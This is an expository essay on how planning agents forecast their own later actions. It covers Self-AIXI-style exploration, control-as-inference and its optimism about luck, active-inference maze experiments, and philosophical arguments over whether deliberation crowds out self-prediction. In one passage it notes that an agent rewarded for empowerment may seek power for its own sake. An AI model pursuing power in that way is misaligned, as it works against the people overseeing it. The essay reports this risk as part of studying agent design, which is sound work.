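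Their proof works because an agent that sometimes acts at random tries every short sequence of actions. Suppose there are two actions and the agent acts at random 10% of the time. It then takes each action with a probability of at least 5%, so it follows any particular sequence of three actions with a probability of at least 1 in 8,000. Badly wrong forecasts about what follows such a sequence would therefore reduce its overall accuracy. Once the distance between its overall forecast and the truth falls below some number β, its average error in valuing actions along that sequence is below 16,000β. With experience β shrinks towards zero, so the errors along all short sequences shrink too. Short sequences are enough because discounting makes the distant future unimportant.

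In the two-stage job, this agent at first starts only by accident, about once in every 20 offers, and then finishes 95% of the time. After it finishes one job, its q is high enough for it to start on purpose. But it still sometimes acts at random, so it declines 5% of jobs and abandons 5% of those it starts. Its long-run average is 0.95 × (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5), or about 8.8 per job offered, instead of 10.

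This is why Kim and Lee can only show that the agent comes close to optimal, within a margin that depends on how often it explores. The exploration rate may have to be very low. They give figures for a related agent that predicts its own future reward directly, without a model of the environment. To guarantee that it ends up within 0.1 of the best value, on a scale from 0 to 1 with a discount factor of 0.99, it should act at random at most once in 10,000 steps.

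Random actions are also dangerous where mistakes are permanent. On the island, an agent that explores 10% of the time would sink on one crossing in 20, and would more likely than not drown within 14 crossings. The theorem allows this because it compares the agent with the best it could do from its current situation, and a drowned agent has no better option. Catt and colleagues note that agents satisfying some of the strongest standards of long-run optimality are certain to die.

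*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* proposes a non-random way to explore, which is to reward the agent for reaching situations where its actions can lead to many distinguishable outcomes. Starting the job leaves two outcomes open and declining leaves one, so a bonus worth more than 2 would make the agent start. But the paper warns that an agent with this drive may seek power for its own sake.

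### When the agent is right to doubt itself

A designer could avoid the trap by building an agent that plans every step and never consults its self-model. Wyeth illustrates the drawback with a robot cleaning up a nuclear site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. An agent like AIXI doesn't predict its own decisions, so it would keep going back into those rooms, planning each time to behave properly. A one-step planner can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

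The two-stage job shows both sides. Suppose a fault makes the agent abandon 80% of the jobs it starts, whatever it selects at the second stage. The forecast of q = 0.2 is then correct. The average results per job, once the exploring agent has learned what it can, are:

| | One-step planner | Two-step planner | One-step planner with 10% random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable agent that wrongly doubts itself | 0 | 10 | 8.8 |
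| Agent with the fault | 0 | −2 | −0.1 |

The two-step planner's self-model learns about the fault, but the planner keeps starting jobs because it doesn't use the self-model for the second step. If these were the only two possibilities, the planner would do better than the exploring agent only when the probability that the agent is reliable was above about 61%.

An agent that started a few jobs as a test and then relied on its record would do nearly as well as the best entry in each row. Kim and Lee's proof assumes that exploration continues at a constant rate, so it doesn't cover such an agent. A test would be a poor idea where one failure is fatal, as on the island, so the agent needs evidence from somewhere else, such as shallow water or another agent like itself.

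### How far the theory applies to language models

Meulemans and colleagues claim that embedded agents are a useful idealised model of AI agents built on *foundation models*, large models trained on broad collections of data. A language model trained on records of agents at work predicts both actions and observations, as ρ does. Meulemans and colleagues have their agents condition on actions partly because foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions.

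Embedded agents resemble the agents developers now build mainly in having a predictor. According to Meulemans and colleagues, developers usually treat the predictive model only as a starting point for a policy, which they then train by reinforcement learning on the results of past behaviour. An embedded agent instead uses its predictor to forecast its own future and chooses its next action based on that forecast. The convergence theorems also assume exact Bayesian updating and a prior that includes the true universe, and training a neural network guarantees neither.

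Kim and Lee show that if their reward-predicting agent learns from a history that another policy produced, it may wrongly come to choose the actions that would be best if that other policy took over afterwards. This suggests a further difficulty for language models, though only by analogy. A language model learns first from text that people wrote, so its estimate of whether it will finish a job may partly reflect how often the people in that text finished theirs.

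## Planning as inference and the later actions it infers

*Planning as inference* treats an agent's later actions as random variables in a probabilistic model, like the weather. The agent supposes that its plan succeeds and infers which actions would probably have led to that success, rather than picking them one by one. The resulting forecast is based on the assumption of success, not on records of past behaviour.

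### Conditioning on success

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the standard method, also known as *control as inference*:

1. Build a model of how each action changes the state of the world (the *dynamics*), and give every available action the same prior probability.
2. Add a yes-or-no *optimality variable* to each time step. It is true with probability exp(r), where r is the reward at that step. Since a probability can't exceed 1, first subtract the largest possible reward from every reward, so that none is above 0.
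3. Condition on all the optimality variables being true, and read off the probabilities of the actions.

The optimality variables don't correspond to anything in the world. They are a device for turning rewards into evidence. Conditioning on them reweights every possible course of events:

P(course of events | success) ∝ P(course of events) · exp(total reward)

Subtracting 10 from each reward in the two-stage job makes finishing worth 0, abandoning −15 and never starting −10. Starting gets a weight of 0.5 × e⁰ + 0.5 × e⁻¹⁵, or about 0.5, and declining gets e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. The agent therefore has about a 99.99% chance of starting, and if it starts, it almost certainly finishes. These probabilities depend on the size of the rewards as well as their order. If the rewards were all a fifth as large, the agent would start 80% of the time and finish 95% of the jobs it started.

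An agent can compute these weights by working backwards from the last step, much as in backward induction. When each action has a certain result, the logarithms of the weights obey

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log of the average of exp Q(s, a) over the actions a

where s′ is the state that follows s. Levine calls V a "soft" value function because it lies close to the maximum when one action is much better than the rest. In the original units, the second stage of the job is worth about 9.3, close to the choice view's 10.

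### The optimism problem

The method goes wrong when luck is involved. Suppose a gamble pays 0 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, while a safe act always pays −3. The expected rewards are −9 and −3, so the safe act is much better. But conditioning on success gives these weights:

Gamble: 0.1 × e⁰ + 0.9 × e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.100

Safe act: e⁻³ ≈ 0.050

The agent takes the gamble about two times in three. Conditioning on success changes its beliefs about luck as well as about its actions. Given that it gambled and succeeded, the probability that it won is 99.96%, although the real chance of winning is 10%. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes this as assuming that the next state will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely.

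A worse loss doesn't put the agent off. If losing cost 1,000 instead of 10, the gamble's expected reward would fall to −900, but its weight would still be 0.100. In Levine's equations, the problem appears as soon as an action can lead to several states:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp V(s′)

One very good outcome can dominate this sum even if it is unlikely. When rewards are normally distributed, the formula adds half the variance to the average, so an option looks better the less predictable it is. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) derives an agent from the exponential rule for a task whose underlying rewards drift over time. That agent does substantially worse than one that never explores, whatever the mix of drift and noise.

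Some researchers use the same formula on purpose to describe a risk-seeking agent. With planning as inference, a designer who only wanted high expected reward gets a risk-seeking agent without meaning to.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's remedy is to stop the agent from revising its beliefs about luck. Instead of using the exact conditional distribution, the agent looks for the closest approximation to it among distributions that leave the dynamics as they are. Only the policy, written q(a | s), can vary. This is a form of *variational inference*, which replaces a difficult distribution with the nearest one from a more convenient family. The agent now maximises

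the expected sum of r(s, a) − log q(a | s)

The second term rewards the agent for keeping its actions random, and the equation for Q becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

which is the Bellman equation's ordinary average over outcomes. The gamble is now worth −9 and the safe act −3, so the agent gambles about once in 400 times.

Levine explains the original mistake as the agent planning as if it could control the dynamics, with a penalty that depends on how much it changes them. In the example, the penalty for making a 10% chance certain is −log 0.1, or about 2.3, which is less than the penalty of 3 for the safe act. The remedy removes this assumed control. Levine admits that it is "a bit unsatisfying", since it departs from the simple idea of conditioning on success. The remedy also depends on the family of approximations used. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026)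 notes that a common simplification, which treats groups of variables as independent, again biases beliefs towards high-value states.

The same optimism about the agent's own later actions is harmless if the agent can act on it. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) studies a related method that starts from an agent's existing behaviour and conditions on success, defined as a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose an agent has finished only 20% of the jobs it started, and success means finishing. Conditioning on success gives a policy of starting and finishing every job. The agent can make its optimistic belief about itself true by following that policy, but it can't make a gamble pay off by acting as if it will.

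The remedy therefore requires the designer to decide which later events are actions and which are luck. The agent from the previous section has a fault that makes it abandon 80% of the jobs it starts, whatever it selects. If the designer leaves abandonment in the policy, the agent infers that it will finish, and it almost always starts. If the designer puts the fault in the dynamics and holds them fixed, starting is worth −2, and the agent starts only 12% of the time. The agent thus treats abandonment roughly as a choice when it is in the policy and as a prediction when it is in the fixed dynamics.

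### Which kind of inference is planning?

"Inference" can mean several different calculations. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, compare three common ones with planning proper:

- *Marginal inference* adds up the weights of all courses of events, including all later actions.
- *MAP inference* (for "maximum a posteriori") finds the single most probable course of events, with one sequence of actions and one run of luck.
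- *Marginal MAP inference* finds the best fixed sequence of actions, averaging over luck.
- *Planning inference* finds the best policy, so later actions can depend on what happens first.

A choice of routes shows how they differ. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) describes a short route, on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage, and a safer but longer route. Suppose each passage is equally likely to be open, and the agent will see which one is open when it arrives. Suppose also that the longer route reaches the goal in any of three ways, each with a probability of 20%, and that only reaching the goal counts.

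| Type of inference | Later actions | Score of short route | Score of long road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Random, at their prior probabilities | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| MAP | One fixed sequence, with one run of luck | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Marginal MAP | One fixed sequence | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Planning | A response to each observation | 1 | 0.6 |

The short route is the right choice, since an agent that looks before turning always gets through. Marginal MAP inference doesn't account for this because it scores "short route, then left" and "short route, then right" as separate plans, each of which fails half the time. MAP inference picks the short route, but only because it assumes that one passage is open and ignores two of the three ways the long road can succeed. Marginal inference works like the prediction view with a self-model that predicts the agent will act at random.

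Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that each of the four calculations maximises the same quantity plus a different bonus for uncertainty. For any distribution over states and actions, the planning bonus exceeds the marginal MAP bonus by the *mutual information* between state and action, which measures how much the agent's action depends on its situation. They call this dependence *reactivity*. If the dynamics are deterministic and the agent knows where it starts, it can foresee every situation and has nothing to react to, so MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference give the same value. For example, if the left passage were always open, all three would score the short route at 1.

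In an ordinary decision problem, letting later actions react to earlier outcomes doesn't make the calculation harder. Backward induction finds the best plan of this kind efficiently, while finding the best fixed sequence of actions by marginal MAP is intractable in general.

To test the theory, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated 5,000 small decision problems with a reward only for reaching a goal at the end. An approximate version of planning inference beat even exact versions of the other methods when the dynamics were highly random, but exact MAP and marginal MAP beat it when there was little randomness. In another test, the agent could give up some reward so that it would need to react less to its environment. The planning method left the environment as it was and received a reward of 1, while a leading marginal MAP method gave up reward to simplify it and received 0.33. Planning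 inference also did better in two of six domains from a 2011 planning competition, the two with substantial randomness.

Reactivity doesn't cure optimism, however. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues value a policy by

(1/λ) · log of the expected value of exp(λ · total reward)

where λ sets the appetite for risk. With λ = 1, the gamble from earlier is still worth −2.3 and still beats the safe act at −3. With λ = 0.01 it is worth −8.95, and as λ approaches 0 the formula gives the expected reward of −9. A designer has to deal with both problems.

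### Inferring a whole policy

Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, avoids the optimism problem by making the policy itself the unknown. Each policy π that assigns one definite action to each state gets a probability

P(π) ∝ exp(expected total reward of π)

The method averages over lucky and unlucky results before applying the exponential, whereas the original method applies the exponential to each result and then averages. The gamble gets a weight of e⁻⁹ and the safe act gets e⁻³, so the probability of gambling is again about 1 in 400.

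Inference over policies agrees with Levine's remedy for a single decision but not always for repeated ones. In Tolpin's example, one action ends the task with a reward of 1. The other gives no reward and has a 50% chance of returning the agent to the same choice. Inference over policies gives the rewarding action a probability of 0.73, while Levine's method gives it 0.55. The results differ because Levine's agent gets a bonus for acting randomly, and gets it again each time it returns to the choice. A policy in Tolpin's model makes the same choice on every visit, so returning brings no benefit.

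Like the policy view, Tolpin's approach treats later actions as parts of one rule. But his inference gives a distribution over rules, not a single best one. His agent draws each action from the learned probabilities, so it could still choose differently on a second visit.

The approximation can also make the agent rely on luck again. Tolpin's algorithm simulates several candidate policies at once and gives more weight to those that do well. He makes the candidates share the same random events, so that none gains weight just by being lucky. In a small slippery grid with a goal worth 5 next to a swamp worth −5, the agent mostly moved away from the swamp first. When Tolpin gave each candidate its own random events, the agent often took the shortest path and risked slipping into the swamp.

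### Active inference and fixed sequences of actions

*Active inference*, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, also treats planning as inference. The agent has a prior distribution over the outcomes it prefers and scores each plan by its *expected free energy*, G. Lower is better:

G = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Risk measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew the true state. Novelty measures how much the agent would learn about how the world works. An agent that minimises G therefore seeks information as well as reward.

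Active inference papers often use "policy" to mean a fixed sequence of actions, and most early versions of active inference scored only such sequences. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this limitation with a game. The player doesn't know which of two side arms pays money and which costs money. A central arm pays nothing but reveals the answer. The player can't switch after trying a side arm.

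Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing −1. Every fixed sequence, including "centre, then left", is worth 0 on average, while "centre, then whichever arm it indicates" is worth 1. An agent that scores fixed sequences may still try the centre because it values information, but it doesn't account for how it will use what it learns.

Friston and colleagues' agent does. For each action u after observation o, it computes

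G(o, u) = immediate cost of u + Σ Q(o′ | u) · Q(u′ | o′) · G(o′, u′)

where the immediate cost is risk plus ambiguity, and the sum runs over the next observations o′ and actions u′. Q(u′ | o′) is the probability that the agent will do u′ after seeing o′, and it is higher for actions with lower G. Like F in the prediction view, this is an average over predicted later actions. But the prediction comes from the agent's own evaluation of those actions, not from its past behaviour. As the randomness in its choices shrinks to zero, the average becomes the choice view's best option.

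To limit the search, the agent ignores actions and outcomes it considers unlikely, such as those with a probability below 1/16. "Sophisticated" here means that the agent has beliefs about its own later beliefs. Unlike a sophisticated person in economics, it doesn't expect its preferences to change.

The game confounds agents based on Bayesian decision theory only if they compare fixed sequences of actions, although Friston and colleagues present it as confounding such agents in general. Ordinary backward induction over the agent's possible later beliefs also finds the plan that is worth 1, and they acknowledge that their method closely resembles this kind of planning.

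### The Reactivity Maze

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, built a test in which an agent must seek information and react to it. The agent moves around a ring of five positions, two of which could be the goal. A cue shows which one is, but leaving the cue puts the agent at a random position, so its next move has to depend on where it lands. The reward is 1 for reaching the right goal and -1 for ending at a wrong position. The agent can instead turn down a "reactivity knob", which makes its moves likely to drop it into a safe sink with a reward of 0.33. If it ends anywhere else with the knob turned down, the reward is -0.33.

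Nuijten and colleagues ran 200 episodes for each method. In a follow-up, Nuijten and de Vries ran 100 for each and added a version of active inference whose later actions could not depend on later states or the goal's location.

| Method | Values information? | Later actions can react? | Reached the right goal, 200 episodes | Reached the right goal, 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | No | Yes | 0% | 0% |
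| Planning inference | No | Yes | 17% | 44% |
| Active inference, fixed sequences | Yes | No | 61% | 12% |
| Active inference, reactions removed | Yes | No | not tested | 1% |
| Active inference, reactions allowed | Yes | Yes | 100% | 98% |
| Sophisticated inference | Yes | Yes | 94% | 95% |

The most informative comparison is the version with reactions removed, which visited the cue in every episode, as the version with reactions allowed did, but almost never reached the right goal. All the active inference agents replanned after each real observation, so replanning isn't enough to prevent this failure. An agent that assumes its later actions are fixed can misjudge its first action, before it has anything new to react to.

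Results for the methods that lacked one ingredient varied widely between the two studies; the fixed-sequence planner, for example, fell from 61% to 12%. The studies used slightly different settings, including a smaller penalty for visiting the cue in the follow-up, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods would do elsewhere. Both methods that combined the two ingredients did well in both studies.

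Nuijten and colleagues also conclude that an agent needs a built-in preference for information to visit the cue reliably, but the maze doesn't establish this for agents in general. Guessing between the two goals is worth 0 on average, the sink is worth 0.33, and using the cue is worth 1, so an agent that planned over its own later beliefs, as AIXI does, would visit the cue for the reward alone. In the follow-up, the planning method could make the agent's later actions depend on the goal's location even if the agent hadn't visited the cue, which may be why it never went there.

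Two other tests support the role of randomness. In a T-shaped maze with deterministic moves, the fixed-sequence planner and sophisticated inference both succeeded every time. In a larger task that required finding a key and unlocking a door, active inference and planning inference each succeeded in 89% of 100 episodes, compared with 4% for marginal inference. The agent could find the key and the door just by moving around, so valuing information for its own sake gave it no advantage.

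### Agents that must infer their own past actions

The agents discussed so far knew their earlier actions but were uncertain about their later ones. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) considers agents that are uncertain about both. The question of whether an agent knows its earlier actions comes from the study of movement, where researchers disagree about whether the brain keeps a copy of its motor commands. An *action-aware* agent has such a copy and only needs to plan ahead, while an *action-unaware* agent has to infer from its observations which sequence of actions it has been following and then decide whether to continue with it.

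The 2025 study compared the two kinds of agent on two navigation tasks in simple grid worlds. The action-unaware agents performed about as well as the action-aware ones, despite having much less information.

Inferring past and future actions together could bring the optimism problem back in a new form. In the standard formula from Friston and colleagues, a sequence of actions is more probable the better it explains past observations and the better its expected future is. Suppose an agent's observations are four times as likely if it turned right as if it turned left, but the sequence that began with a left turn has an expected free energy lower by 2. The weights are 0.8 for right and 0.2 × e², or about 1.48, for left. The agent then assigns a 65% probability to having turned left, because that sequence has the better expected future.

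Clear observations would prevent this mistake, since no plausible advantage could outweigh them. A simple grid world may provide such observations. An action-aware agent avoids the mistake altogether because it treats its past actions as known, but it can still draw false conclusions about the world from having taken those actions.

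## Can an agent that is still deciding assign probabilities to its own actions?

Self-AIXI and the embedded agents assign probabilities to all of their own actions, including the one they are about to choose. Several philosophers think this is a mistake. One of them, Isaac Levi, used the slogan *deliberation crowds out prediction*, meaning that while someone is deciding whether to do something, she can't also forecast whether she will do it. If that is right, no agent can have a complete self-model while it is deciding.

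Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* distinguishes two versions of the thesis. On the weak version, an agent doesn't assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any option it is choosing among. On the strong version, it assigns its options no probability at all. An agent deciding whether to start the two-stage job would violate the weak thesis if it were certain it would start, and the strong thesis if it thought starting was 60% likely.

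The strong thesis also rules out probabilities for some things other than the agent's own actions. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent thinks the opaque box is 60% likely to hold the million. Because the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent must also think it is about 60.2% likely to take one box, since (0.6 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01) ≈ 0.602. If it isn't allowed to assign a probability to its choice, it isn't allowed to assign one to the contents of the box either. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepts results of this kind and concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem.

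### Spohn's two arguments

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues first that probabilities for acts do no work:

1. A person's choice depends on how much she likes each act, which depends on what she thinks would result and how much she likes those results.
2. The probability that she will perform the act appears nowhere in this.
3. A model of decisions should contain only beliefs and desires that show up in choices and preferences.
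4. So it should contain no probabilities for acts.

His second argument is about measurement. Bayesians often measure a person's probability for an event by the bets she will accept. If $4 is the most she will pay for a ticket that pays $6 if it rains, her probability of rain is 2/3. The test works because buying the ticket doesn't affect the rain.

A ticket on her own act is different, as an example from Rabinowicz shows. Suppose she can do A or B, and B is worth 4 more to her. Someone offers her a ticket that costs 10 and pays 15 if she does A. The net gain of 5 makes A the better act, so she buys the ticket and does A. If the ticket instead costs 4 and pays 6, the gain is only 2, so B is still better and she refuses. Each ticket costs two-thirds of what it pays, so both would be fair if her probability of doing A were 2/3. She accepts one and refuses the other because of how much they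 add to the value of A, so her answers don't measure her belief about what she will do.

The mathematician Frank Ramsey, who developed this way of measuring belief in 1926, seems to have noticed the limitation. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote his remark that a person's present act is "something it is within our power to make true or false", not something she is trying to find out.

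Rabinowicz replies that buying a ticket on A is not the same as doing A. An agent who has any doubt that she would go through with A might refuse the first ticket, because she could lose 10. Spohn's argument works only if she is certain that she will do whatever is best, and the weak thesis rules out that certainty whenever she can work out which act is best.

In Rabinowicz's repaired version of the argument, merely offering her the ticket makes her more likely to do A, so the bet changes the probability it was meant to measure. But a ticket on something she will do next year would also give her a motive to do it, and few people conclude that nobody can assign probabilities to next year's actions. He thinks the mistake is equating probabilities with betting rates. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, agrees, and gives an example that doesn't involve choice. He is highly confident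 that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake. He had that confidence before anyone offered the bet, even though the bet would destroy it.

The remaining argument is that these probabilities are useless. Rabinowicz suggests that a deliberator can use them to decide which options deserve her time, since an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose needs little thought. He reports Spohn's answer that this use belongs to a theory of how people deliberate, not to decision theory. The distinction matters less to a designer with limited computing power. AlphaZero saves effort this way, using a network's move predictions to decide which moves to examine.

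### Levi's argument from empty rules

Levi's argument is more ambitious. Suppose an agent prefers A to B:

1. If she is certain that she won't do something, it isn't an option for her.
2. Suppose she has probabilities for A and B, and they fix the prices at which she would bet.
3. If someone offers her a ticket that pays 10 if she does A, she can do A and buy the ticket. Even at a price of 10, this leaves her as well off as doing A alone, and better off than doing B.
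4. So her fair price for the ticket is the full 10, which makes her probability of doing A equal to 1.
5. She is then certain that she won't do B, so B isn't an option.
6. The same reasoning removes every inferior act. The rules of rational choice would never rule out anything that was still an option.
7. Rules of choice must sometimes rule something out, so she shouldn't have such probabilities.

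Rabinowicz objects to the fourth step. A person may be willing to do two things together but unwilling to do one of them if she might not do the other. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve and accelerate, but if she doubts that she will swerve, she shouldn't accelerate. Levi answers that someone who is deciding controls both the act and the bet, so doubts about whether she will do A have no place. In his view, a bet considered "on its own" is a bet for someone who isn't deliberating.

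Hájek's better objection is that an agent can be certain that she will choose the best option without yet knowing which one it is. A chess program that always plays the move its search ranks highest can't identify that move until the search ends, and meanwhile it could sensibly assign probabilities to several moves. Levi's argument works only for an agent that has finished calculating and so has nothing left to deliberate about.

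Levi also thinks that Rabinowicz overstates his position by attributing to him the view that these probabilities are contradictory or incoherent. Speaking for Spohn too, he writes that "neither of us maintain that one cannot assign credal probabilities" (degrees of belief) to one's options. He claims instead that such probabilities can't be used, as probabilities usually are, to set the value of bets and acts, so for deliberation they are "a useless epiphenomenon". He also corrects the weak thesis, saying that an agent can be certain that she will take one of her options, and that an option may even have a probability of 0 as long as she still regards it as a serious possibility. This makes the dispute much smaller, because almost everyone in it agrees that an agent's probability of doing A is not in itself a reason to do A.

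The philosopher James Joyce, one of Levi's main opponents, calls it "always fallacious" to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it (quoted by Liu and Price). *Does deliberation limit prediction?* questions the "always", since someone who enjoys defying predictions has a reason to consult them. Joyce still thinks the probabilities an agent assigns to her own acts help explain how a decision produces an act. On his account, an agent who controls whether she does A believes that deciding to do A will lead her to do it. As A comes to look better, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and once she is certain, she has decided. She needs no prior evidence for this belief because having it makes it true.

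### Transparency

Hájek also objects that the strong thesis makes beliefs disappear and come back for no good reason. Suppose that in the afternoon a diner thinks it 50% likely that he will have red wine tonight. According to the thesis, he loses that probability when he starts to deliberate at seven, and has one again only once he has chosen. Bayesian agents are supposed to change their beliefs only in response to evidence, and starting to deliberate isn't evidence about which wine he will have. Hájek finds it odd, too, that onlookers may forecast the diner's choice while the diner, who has all their evidence and can also feel his own inclinations, may not.

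Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps in an agent's probabilities are ordinary. An airport arrivals board shows no usable time while its flaps are turning. Similarly, if a detective was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it but is now considering new evidence, it would be misleading to say she is still 75% sure.

Their main defence rests on what philosophers call *transparency*. If someone asks me whether I believe it is raining, I answer by considering whether it is raining, not by examining my beliefs. Richard Moran, whose account they follow, says the same is true of action. A person who asks herself "What am I going to do now?" answers by considering what to do. She then knows what she will do because she has decided, not because she has studied her habits.

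Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at breakfast. The owner asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. The first question calls for a decision and the second for a forecast. If she instead asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it *today*, his decision settles both questions. This also answers Hájek's point about onlookers. The guest knows more than they do about what he will eat, but only because he decides it.

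Liu and Price acknowledge that much depends on what counts as an agent. Suppose the guest carries a phone that forecasts his choices from his past orders. The guest and the phone together assign a probability to his ordering toast even while he is deciding. They would say that the phone isn't part of the agent, because it takes no responsibility for the decision.

A software agent with a self-model is much like the guest with his phone. One part of the program can forecast the present action while another part chooses it, and the argument from transparency does not rule this out. The argument does give a reason for the choosing part not to count the forecast in an action's favour. Self-AIXI already meets that condition, since it compares actions using forecasts of later steps only. It does need a probability for the present action afterwards, to update its self-model.

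### Later acts

The prediction view is about later steps, which most defenders of the strong thesis allow an agent to forecast. Levi holds that someone at the first stage of a problem may well have probabilities for what she will choose at the second, just as she may for another person's choices. Ramsey thought a person could ask whether he would be able to keep something up, though only by "dissociating" his future self. Joyce likewise holds that an agent is free to ignore evidence about her own acts only when she is deliberating about them now.

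Spohn was at first less willing to accept probabilities for later acts. In 1977 he considered the remark that he was very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He took it to mean that he was unlikely to be in a situation where wearing shorts would be best, for example because somebody had offered him 1,000 marks to do it. This is a form of the choice view, since only the circumstances are uncertain and the later self is sure to respond to them correctly. By 1999, Rabinowicz reports, Spohn had accepted probabilities for later acts. Frederic Schick still objected, at least to certainty about them, arguing that a person can already agonise over a future choice.

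Rabinowicz shows that banning such forecasts altogether would leave an agent without probabilities it sometimes needs to make a decision. In one of his games, the first player can stop, which gives both players 9, or go on. The second player can then stop, which gives both 0, or go on. Finally, the first player chooses between 10 each and 0 each. He should go on at the start only if he is more than 90% sure that the second player will go on and that he himself will then choose 10 each.

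In the two-stage job, the agent needs q, the probability that it will finish *if it starts*. It can estimate q without assigning a probability to starting. So even if the strong thesis is true, it barely weakens the prediction view.

### When predicting is a way of not deciding

Forecasting later acts raises a different worry. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, complains that Hájek's examples, such as choosing wine, are too easy. She borrows a harder one from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. A woman is thinking of running a marathon, which would take months of training, but she has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Believing she will stick to the training goes against her evidence, but if she believes she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve or promise to do it.

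In a second case, the runner is sure to keep training, but she can run only if she wins a place in a lottery, and her chance of winning is 30%. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. Vavova argues that the runner herself should not treat them alike, because she can decide to keep training but can't decide to win a lottery. If she bets against herself in the first case, she treats her own choice as something that will merely happen to her, and she may bring about her own failure.

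Marušić takes this further in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). He argues that when a future act is up to us, we should settle whether we will do it by deciding, based on reasons for acting rather than on statistics. Someone with good enough reasons to keep a promise can therefore rationally believe that she will keep it, even against the evidence. If she instead says "I'll probably give up," she is evading a decision that is hers to make, even though she sounds as if she is reporting a fact.

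Vavova defends a weaker thesis, that deliberation complicates prediction. She thinks a smoker who wants to quit should know how often people fail, so that he can find support and choose a good moment. She suggests that the runner might put her chance of failing below the 70% that her record implies, because the outcome is up to her, or might accept the figure but be less confident in it.

The problem with the first suggestion is that her earlier resolutions were also up to her, so the 30% already reflects what happens when the outcome depends on her. If every such runner raised her estimate for this reason, the group would be overconfident. More than half of the people who opened John's savings accounts defaulted, even though making the deposits was up to them.

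Evidence that deciding makes a difference can justify a higher estimate. Suppose the agent in the two-stage job has finished 20% of the jobs it started casually, but 50% of those it started after committing to finish. If it commits now, it can use q = 0.5, and starting is worth 2.5. If its commitments have never changed how often it finishes, q stays at 0.2, and an agent that starts because it believes it will finish loses 2 on average. Marušić has a point about people who use their statistics as an excuse, but a designer can measure how much committing raises an agent's completion rate.

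### The five-and-ten problem

For a formal agent, the weak thesis is partly a matter of arithmetic. An agent can't condition on an action it has ruled out, because the usual definition of conditional probability is

P(outcome | A) = P(outcome and A) / P(A)

and P(A) would be zero.

An agent that reasons by logical proof doesn't divide by anything, but it can go wrong in a similar way. In the *five-and-ten problem*, a well-known puzzle in the theory of ideal agents, a program can take a $5 note or a $10 note and is designed to get as much money as possible. Using its own code, it searches for proofs that "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds such a proof with x larger than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

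This program takes the 5, even though it looks sensible. Let S be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose S has a proof. The program finds it, or another that favours the 5, and takes the 5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the 5 pays 5.
3. The second half is also true. In logic, an "if" statement whose first part is false counts as true whatever comes after it, and the program doesn't take the 10.
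4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The program can prove this too, since it knows its own code.
5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" can prove S itself.
6. So S has a proof, and if the program searches for long enough, it takes the 5.

Everything the program proves is true, but it wrongly treats "if I take the 10, I get 0" as information about what would happen if it took the 10. The statement is true only because the program does not take the 10. Philosophers call such a conditional *vacuous*.

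The program can also prove that taking the 10 yields 10. Together with S, this proves that it won't take the 10, so the problem would disappear if the program could never prove that it won't take an action. One fix is to add a rule that if the program ever proves it won't take some action, it takes that action immediately. As long as its proofs are reliable, it will then never find such a proof, so it can't prove S.

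### Giving every action some probability

The more common fix is to give every action a small positive probability, as Everitt and colleagues do in their model. The rule that everything possible must have a probability above zero is called *regularity*.

Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, uses a similar rule in a model of deliberation from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. At each stage, the agent updates the probability of each act by multiplying it by the act's value and dividing by the average value of all her acts, weighted by their current probabilities. If she begins at 50% for each note, the average is 7.5, and her probability of taking the 10 rises to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. If she begins at 0% for the 10, it stays at 0%. Joyce therefore doesn't allow deliberation to cut a poor act's probability straight to zero, because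 the agent could then never reconsider it.

An agent that gives every action a positive probability can calculate an expected value for each one, but that value can still be wrong. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it will take a $10 note rather than a $5 note. Nine-tenths of that probability is for cases where someone has tampered with the agent and swapped the $10 note for a worthless copy. Conditional on taking the $10 note, it expects 0.1 × $10 = $1, so it takes the $5 note. Its beliefs are consistent, and it never sees evidence that would correct them.

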